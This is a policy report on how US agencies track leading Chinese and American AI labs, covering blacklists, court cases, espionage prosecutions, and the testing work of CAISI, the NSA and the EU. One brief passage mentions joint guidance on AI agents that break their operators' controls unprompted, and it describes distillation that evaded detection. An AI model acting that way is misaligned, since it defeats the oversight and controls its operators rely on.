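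In June 2025 a senior American official went further, telling Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get restricted chips (OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*). The official was anonymous and published no evidence. If the claims are accurate, some part of the government was watching DeepSeek closely by then. The claims also matched a growing belief in Washington that DeepSeek had exaggerated its abilities and depended on American technology (The Japan Times (2025)). Because officials had underestimated the lab once, they had some incentive to attribute its success to theft.

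### The Chinese releases of 2026

The government has become much faster at testing Chinese models after their release. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025, eight months after R1's release (NIST (2025)). When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI had results by May. It took about as long with GLM-5.2, which came out in June.

Warning before a release is a harder test, and there is little public evidence of how well the agencies do it. Their annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, named no lab and so gave no hint of any of these releases. CAISI came closest to a public warning in November 2025, when it judged an earlier Kimi model the most capable yet from China. That gave readers reason to watch its developer, Moonshot, eight months before Kimi K3 appeared, but did not tell them when the next model would come or how good it would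 be. The agencies may have given much more specific warnings in private.

Expectations had at least become more realistic. In 2024, the common view in Washington was that China was two years behind, according to From the New World. By June 2026 Sacks, who had left the White House, put the American lead at six to nine months (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). A few weeks later Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave the same range, and Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, said about six months (Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*). Chhabra thought the lead could be about 18 months without distillation, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

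Officials still reacted strongly to Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model in July and within two days had suspended new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Liu, 2026, *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled by it?*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and export blacklisting were "on the table" (Thorbecke, *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*). If officials expected Chinese labs to trail by only six to nine months, K3 should not have shocked them much. As in 2025, the alarm probably reflected the model's popularity as much as its ability.

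This time, however, officials gave far more detail than any official had given about DeepSeek in January 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, using an internal platform that switched between ways of gaining access to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand (NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). The claim about distillation could have come from Anthropic, which made the same accusation. The information about servers probably came from somewhere else, perhaps export investigators, a supplier or an intelligence agency.

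Both claims remain contested. Moonshot denies distilling American models. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account of the chips. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV objected that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available for long enough to distil. But labs usually distil after the main training run, so Moonshot could have had a working K3 in May and still improved it with Fable's outputs in June. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the claims are true.

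Even with the labs' help, officials would have trouble seeing the full extent of distillation. Baker pointed out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published assessments of it, but each can see only what happens on its own platform. Someone would have to combine their records to spot a Chinese lab moving from one platform to another.

The government's new process for reviewing advanced models is little help with this, because it exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. An executive at a company that officials had briefed said the exemption made no sense, since open models can be just as dangerous (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Chinese labs would be unlikely to submit their models anyway. Unless an agency has secretly obtained a copy, its analysts can't examine a Chinese model closely until its public release.

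## How accurate are the official company lists and the cases against researchers?

Intelligence agencies keep their assessments of foreign labs secret, but the government acts publicly on some of its judgements when it blacklists a company or charges a researcher with a crime. Outsiders can compare these decisions with what came out later. These cases are a skewed sample of what the agencies know, because officials also consider law and diplomacy when they decide whom to name.

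### How a company gets onto the Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described the test for inclusion in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). A company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States and have certain ties to the Chinese state. These ties include affiliation with the military or with the commission that oversees state-owned companies. A company can also qualify by contributing to China's defence industry, for instance by knowingly receiving help through technology programmes that military planners started.

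This test does not measure the quality of a company's AI, so a mediocre lab with the required connections would qualify, while the best lab in China would be left out if it did no business in the United States.

The Pentagon cannot sign contracts with a listed company, and from June 30, 2027 it cannot buy the company's products through contractors either, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Listed companies can still sell to ordinary Americans.

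Under a 2024 amendment, the Department of Defense must publish its reason for each listing. Its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the same two reasons for Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime: an indirect affiliation with the state-assets commission and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. For Tencent it gives only one, an indirect affiliation with the military. It does not mention any company's AI models.

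The ministry oversees China's technology and industrial policies, according to WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* (2026). The Pentagon also cited ties to it when listing the car makers BYD and NIO, so the criterion is too broad to be much use for finding leading AI labs. Alibaba and Baidu both say their listing has no basis.

### The February list

Reports differ on whether the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list in February or June 2026. On February 13 it posted a version that included both companies, but withdrew it within minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military*. Their listing therefore took effect only when the Pentagon released a new version on June 8.

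The two versions were almost identical. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the one notable difference was that the June list kept ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies, which the February version had dropped. Both companies make memory chips, which AI systems need in large quantities. Critics of China in Washington had objected to the companies' removal.

A Pentagon spokesperson said the department had taken the list down to review it for updates, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military*. The delay was more likely due to President Trump's planned meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. The chipmakers' ties to the Chinese state probably changed very little in four months, so their removal and return look like a change of policy.

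The June list had 188 entities, up from 134 in 2025. The Pentagon added 65 and removed ten after finding that they did not operate in the United States, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Some news reports counted only about two dozen additions, probably because they left out subsidiaries. In November the Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec, a drug-research company, to comply with a court order. Alibaba is still on the list. It won an injunction on October 26, but only against a rule that penalised Pentagon contractors for sharing its lobbyists, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

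### What judges found in the files

Court cases are the best public evidence of how officials choose names, because the Pentagon has to explain its reasoning. The smartphone maker Xiaomi sued in 2021 over its place on an earlier list, made under a 1999 law. Americans could not own shares in companies on that list.

The Pentagon's case for listing Xiaomi was a two-page memo that cited two facts from the company's annual report, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). Xiaomi was investing heavily in AI and 5G, and the industry ministry had given its chief executive, Lei Jun, an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". The memo misquoted the law and stated that Xiaomi met the criteria for listing without explaining why.

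The judge considered both facts weak evidence. Phone makers everywhere were adding AI and 5G, so this reasoning could have put almost any Chinese technology company on the list. More than 500 entrepreneurs had won the award, including the makers of a chilli sauce and an infant formula. The judge also took "affiliated" to mean effective control or common ownership, and the Pentagon had no evidence of either.

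Xiaomi had meanwhile lost about $10 billion in market value, and a European customer had withdrawn from a planned partnership. The judge blocked the designation in March, and the court cancelled it in May with the Pentagon's agreement.

The Pentagon has done better in court since Congress widened the test. In 2025 it won district court cases against Hesai, which makes sensors for self-driving cars, and DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones. DJI's appeal shows how little evidence the government needs. China's main planning agency had named DJI one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and a news article described the subsidies and tax breaks that such centres get. The Pentagon inferred that DJI was receiving them. In August 2026 the appeals judges called that inference reasonable, although DJI denied receiving any help through the scheme. DJI also argued that Volkswagen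 and Nissan had the same status, but the judges said the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company first.

The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, so the D.C. Circuit told the lower court to reconsider the finding that DJI does so, reading the classified version if necessary. Four days later, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let the company respond before listing it. The court left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrects this.

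A Pentagon win in these cases means only that a reasonable official could have reached the department's conclusion, not that the conclusion was right or that the company leads its field.

The Pentagon made a much cruder mistake in the WuXi AppTec case. According to Ropes & Gray, a fund belonging to a state-owned aerospace group had 5.32% of its money invested in WuXi, and the Pentagon, relying on a web posting, said that the group owned 5.32% of WuXi. The fund held about $200,000 of WuXi's stock, or roughly 0.001% of the company, so the Pentagon overstated the stake by a factor of about 5,000. Its two other reasons for listing WuXi relied on records that only named the company or a subsidiary as an outside laboratory in clinical studies. Customers cancelled, paused or moved work within weeks of the listing.

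Anyone able to read a fund report could have caught the first error without secret sources or knowledge of biotechnology. Judging an AI lab is harder, and Alibaba's and Baidu's listings came out on the same day. Still, the court cases do not give an error rate for the whole list, because few of the 188 entities have sued and those with the strongest cases are the most likely to sue.

### The Commerce Department's list

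The Entity List is more relevant to AI because it can cut a lab off from American chips. Sellers need a licence to send American technology to a listed company, and officials normally presume they will refuse it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

Officials can list a company if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The company need not operate in the United States. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote, but must vote unanimously to remove one. Congress exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review, so outsiders seldom see the evidence.

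The US Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to its Entity List in January 2025, and said that the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Seventeen months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was briefly the strongest Chinese model. Somebody in government had clearly noticed the company early, although the listing was not a forecast of that success.

DeepSeek is absent from the published list for a different reason. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. DeepSeek's absence therefore doesn't show that the agencies had overlooked it.

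The government can also take a long time to act on its suspicions. In 2024 it began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that may have diverted Nvidia chips to China. Commerce asked for the company's sales records in May 2025 but did not list it until November 23, 2026, ten days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly about the delay. The same notice covered Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. According to a person quoted in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Commerce therefore did not have to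 show that any diversion had happened.

### The lists beside the leading Chinese labs

On the tests described earlier, three labs held the lead among Chinese models between November 2025 and July 2026. The table shows the status of these labs and four better-known companies on the two lists.

| Company | Led Chinese models | 1260H list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | November 2025, July 2026 | Not on the June 2026 list | Officials raised the possibility in July 2026; not among November's additions |
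| DeepSeek | April 2026 | Not on the June 2026 list | Panel approved it; administration held off |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | June 2026 | Not on the June 2026 list | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | No, but close in December 2025 | June 2026 | Singapore subsidiary only, November 2026 |
| Baidu | No | June 2026 | No known listing |
| Tencent | No | January 2025 | No known listing |
| SenseTime | No | On the June 2026 list | October 2019, over surveillance in Xinjiang |

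The Pentagon's list includes none of the three labs that held the lead, so it would be a very poor guide to the best Chinese AI, though that is not its purpose. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are large companies that trade with Americans and have many links to the Chinese state. The three labs are much younger, and it is debatable whether giving away a model that Americans download counts as operating in the United States.

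Officials may have known about these labs and still left them off the list. A senior official had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military a year before the June list appeared. If the government had good evidence for that, DeepSeek would seem to meet the military part of the test more clearly than Baidu does. Perhaps Pentagon lawyers doubted that it operated in the United States, or officials did not want another dispute with Beijing, but the public record does not show the reason.

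### Which American labs did the government choose?

The government has also identified leading companies at home, where secrecy and distance are less of an excuse for mistakes. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Two years later the Pentagon gave four labs contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks.

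Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, offers a rough independent check for each date. Its users read two anonymous models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. It measures which answers people prefer, so its scope is narrower than that of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Date | Companies the government chose | Among the top American labs on the leaderboard | Top labs missing |
|---|---|---|---|
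| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic | None |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Google, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic | None |
| May 2026 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI, SpaceX | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic |

The 2023 group included every obvious leader and some less advanced companies. Inflection, for example, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft within a year. Eight more companies, including Adobe and IBM, joined that September. But a company could join only by agreeing to the commitments, so a strong lab that refused would have been missing even if officials understood its work well.

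The Pentagon's four choices in 2025 match the leaderboard exactly, but anyone who followed AI news could have named the same four.

Anthropic was absent in 2026 because of a dispute with the Pentagon, not because of its models. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". A California judge ruled for Anthropic in March 2026, but appeals judges in Washington refused to block the label in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

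Several of the eight companies were on the list for reasons other than the quality of their models. Nvidia and Oracle mainly supply chips and computing power, which a classified network also needs. SpaceX, however, had bought xAI, a leading lab, in February.

### The China Initiative

The government has a worse record with individuals than with companies, and its mistakes with individuals did more harm. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it in February 2022, after years of complaints that it treated researchers of Chinese descent as suspects.

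The department never published a full account of the programme. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants. That figure makes the programme look somewhat worse than it was, because many of the accused lived in China and never came to trial. But only about a quarter of the cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Many of the academic cases were about whether a professor had declared Chinese jobs or funding on a form.

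Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was one of those professors. Prosecutors charged Hu in February 2020 with hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which had funded some of Hu's research. At the trial in 2021, an FBI agent admitted using false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted Hu that September. By then Hu had spent more than a year under home confinement and lost the Tennessee job, which the university later restored.

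Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more prominent. The FBI arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors alleged that he had concealed Chinese connections when applying for an Energy Department grant. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials told them that applicants didn't have to disclose those connections at the time. Chen had been away from MIT for 371 days, and afterwards he was afraid to apply for federal research money.

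Some of the other cases were sound. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from American companies, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The FBI had worked with one of the companies, GE Aviation, to lure Xu to Belgium. Another jury convicted Charles Lieber, a leading Harvard chemist, of lying about payments and a post from a Chinese university, but prosecutors did not accuse him of spying.

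The failures also made researchers from China more reluctant to talk to the government, including those who had never been charged.

### Two cases at AI labs

The best-known AI prosecution began with an internal investigation at Google. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on its supercomputing data centres. In 2022 Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account, eventually more than 500, while secretly working with two companies in China. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Ding hid the transfers by copying material into a notes application and converting it to PDFs.

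Google noticed some of the uploads in December 2023, more than a year and a half after they began. Ding told an investigator that the files were a record of his work, then had a colleague scan his badge to make it look as if he was in the office. Three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The FBI got involved only after that. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

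Google described Ding as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). He might never have appeared on a list of leading AI researchers, but he had access to designs that a competitor could use. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over alleged theft of Google's AI secrets, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

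OpenAI found its suspected spy faster. On September 30, 2026, a specialist team sweeping a conference room for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television. Someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to RTTNews' *Saudi Man Arrested For Installing 'sophisticated' Recording Device In OpenAI Office* (2026). The company identified an employee as the suspect, found a similar device in that person's bag on October 5, and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested the employee on October 9.

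Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that the accused was an engineer on the product team who had no authority to enter the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research. Prosecutors have charged the engineer, who has not stood trial, with trying to intercept conversations, which carries at most five years in prison. They have not charged anyone with spying for a foreign government, and OpenAI says it has no sign that the engineer took model weights or source code.

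In both cases the company spotted the suspicious behaviour and the FBI then built a criminal case. Investigators can build such cases well without understanding much about AI, because they work from access records, camera footage, travel and undeclared jobs. But an agency has to understand researchers' work to decide which of them matter most. The labs could supply some of that knowledge when the government helps them vet staff, but the FBI cannot use importance as a sign of guilt. The earlier filter example showed that even a good method of finding rare people produces mostly wrong names, and spies are probably much rarer than important researchers.

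## Which public bodies track frontier AI, and what can they see?

Google and OpenAI each noticed a suspected thief before the FBI did, and labs are usually the first to know what their new models can do. As a partial remedy, Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments measure what AI systems can do, follow research, and watch the effects of systems already in use. They argued that lawmaking is too slow for AI and that officials who rely on companies for information cannot tell which developments matter. Monitoring would give officials early warning of harmful products and of capabilities with great strategic importance.

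Governments have since set up much of the testing. American and British institutes test models, often before release, and EU law lets officials demand information. Governments do much less to measure AI's effects on society, and they mostly leave the tracking of research and researchers to private groups.

### Four bodies compared

The table covers the four most important public bodies. The NSA centre's row on foreign models is blank because the NSA does not publish that kind of work.

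| | CAISI (US) | NSA AI Security Center (US) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Commerce Department | NSA | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| Legal power over labs | None | None, though the NSA director designates models | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with five labs | Up to 30 days for designated models, if the lab agrees | Some models, by agreement | No routine testing, but labs must report large models |
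| Staff and budget | Small staff; $10 million a year | Not public | Over 100 technical staff; about $80 million a year | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
| What it publishes | Test reports until summer 2026; guidance since | Security guidance | Test results and research | Guidelines, a code of practice and, by law, a list of the riskiest models |
| Foreign models | Tests Chinese models after release | Not public | Tests American and Chinese models | Can evaluate any general-purpose model on the EU market |

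CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed twice, with less change to its work. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump wants officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see the most it can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. This is the best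 access any civilian American agency has to unpublished capabilities, but it depends on the labs' continued agreement.

CAISI is fragile because it has no permanent basis in law and its leadership keeps changing. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to become director, but lost the job after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic (Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Few people with Burns's knowledge would make the same sacrifice after seeing that. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months.

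The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI still had only an acting head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it the money it needs. Its whole budget would pay for 20 people at the $500,000 that a typical AI software engineer earns in industry, with nothing left for computers. Britain spends about eight times as much.

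The NSA set up its centre in 2023 mainly to protect AI systems. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, said the centre would use foreign intelligence to help secure the AI in military networks and defence companies, and help American firms guard their technology from theft (Breaking Defense). A year later President Biden told the centre to develop secret tests of how much AI models could help hackers. The centre can do this work without ranking the world's labs, though it needs to know which American models are worth stealing and who might steal them.

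In October 2026 the centre, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, worked with CAISI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, on guidance for labs. The guidance covers incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without being told to, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The guidance's last stage is reporting the incident, but all ten practices are voluntary, so a lab can still choose not to report an incident that would show officials how capable its unreleased model is.

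UK AISI has more money and publishes more, but it too depends on voluntary access. Most of the models it wants to examine belong to American companies, which could stop sharing them without breaking any British law.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, it can demand technical documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

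To decide which models deserve this attention, the law starts with training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that level or learning that it will. Notice can therefore arrive before the model is finished, and no American agency has a legal right to such early information. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

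The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than three days, so the rule should catch every very large training run whose developer intends to sell in Europe. But it misses efficient developers. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, and needed comparatively little more to turn it into R1. If the rule had been in force, DeepSeek would not have had to notify anyone about R1, which caused so much alarm in January 2025. The version of Qwen3 that nearly matched Grok 4 with a hundredth of its compute would also have been below the threshold.

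Other gaps follow from what the rule counts:

- A developer that distils another lab's model can reach the same capability with less training of its own.
- Some models improve greatly when they spend longer working on each answer, and that computing does not count as training.
- A lab that keeps a model for internal use, or never offers it in Europe, may have no duty to notify.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other signs, such as its test results or number of business users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. This is sensible, but someone has to notice the model first. The threshold also does little to rank the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold amount of training compute, while GPT-5, which is more capable, used about six times.

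### Executive Order 14409

The United States chose to look for dangerous capabilities directly. The Trump administration took more interest in unreleased models because Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes this as a turn away from the administration's earlier hands-off policy. An early draft of Trump's executive order would have made government review compulsory, and a later draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump signed a milder version on June 2, 2026.

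Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified benchmarks of AI models' hacking ability and decide how high a score should trigger a review.
2. The NSA director consults the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA, then decides whether a model passes that threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.
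3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which might be companies that run power grids or hospitals and want to fix their software before attackers get a similar model.

Officials cannot use the section to create a compulsory licence, permit or approval for new models. A developer that refuses to take part can release its model anyway.

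The 30 days come before release to partners, which may be earlier than public release, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that labs could run the review alongside their other pre-release work and so lose no time. He also said that the process was meant for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and would not cover every minor update (Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026)). If the NSA applies it that way, it could miss gradual progress between major models unless CAISI's agreements cover it.

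An official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework by early August but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House kept it private after showing a draft to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text by September 10. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the NSA director has designated, or how many labs have said no.

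The most common criticism of the order is that it covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or do much of a lab's own research, would not qualify unless it was also very good at hacking. Many of the strongest models would probably qualify anyway, because skill at writing software helps with both hacking and AI research. Biology is the more worrying gap. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but Trump's order gives it no role. The agencies leading the work do, however, have to consult the head of its parent institute.

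A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had also followed instructions from above to take down the announcement of its May agreements (Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026)). In the same article, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said that labs have commercial reasons to advertise their models' power, so the government needs to be able to check for itself. The order helps the government check only one kind of power.

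The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that the NSA helps to set the standard and its director decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The federation suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. It also wants NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

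The test questions need to stay secret, but the research centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, so they could check the NSA's work without publishing it. Public criteria for choosing partners would also make favouritism easier to spot. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the choice of partners against companies that had fallen out with the administration, as Anthropic had.

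The order lets the NSA regularly examine the best American hacking models from companies that cooperate. When identifying leading labs, its analysts can then compare a Chinese model with something better than the latest public release. The order doesn't give them similar access to unreleased Chinese models.

### Testing the Chinese models

CAISI's published tests show most clearly what a public body can learn about a foreign lab. CAISI has combined its more recent results with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

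probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses. CAISI weights hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. It then converts ability to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. That 199-point difference multiplies the odds by about 3.1, so Opus 4.6 would solve about 76% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance.

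| Chinese model | Date of report | Example of a score | CAISI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Software repair: 55%, against 63% for GPT-5 | Behind on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Software repair: 56%, against 63% for GPT-5 | Best Chinese model yet, but behind American leaders |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Hacking puzzles: 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5 | About 8 months behind |
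| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Exploiting browser flaws: 21%, against 57% for Mythos Preview | Similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Simulated network attack: step 17 of 32, against 28.5 for the best American models | Well behind on hacking |

The eight-month figure for V4 Pro averages very different results. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 in science and mathematics, but it scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract reasoning and 44% against 78% on rewriting programs in another language. An official interested mainly in scientific research could reasonably call the models nearly equal. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks, so that score is less certain than most others.

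Open weights make a model much easier to test. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or secretly substitute a different model. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. The American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, which is fair for comparing maximum ability. But the public cannot use them in that state, so the practical difference for an ordinary hacker would have been smaller than the scores imply. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits.

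Kimi K3 was the hardest case because people were excited about it before the evidence came in. The day after its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which produces the part of software that users see, in tests by the evaluation company Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it far behind the leading American models. The testers gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of success, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

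Both results could be right, since designing a web page and breaking into a browser are different skills. The joint assessment did not cover general ability. It also based K3's overall hacking score on that one benchmark, because of how Moonshot was hosting the model before it published the weights. In the simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and the designers had deliberately left a way in. Scores also varied slightly between reports, with GLM-5.2 getting 24% on the browser benchmark, up from 21% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier.

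Some objections concern politics. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the first results to announce that "American AI dominates". The same release called DeepSeek a leading developer. CAISI also measures how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. This result is useful to a buyer but has no bearing on how advanced the lab is.

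Lutnick's comments are a reason to read the press releases sceptically, but the test results look sound. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, even though CAISI's department promotes American AI. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, has also found that the best open models trail on hacking. It estimated that the gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025 and had since shrunk to four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

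### What a test leaves out

A benchmark score doesn't show how many people built a model. According to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and the company's market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in the six months after it listed in Hong Kong. Those facts came from public business information, and the report names no researcher. To learn who solved the hard problems, an agency would have to use papers, former colleagues and secret sources.

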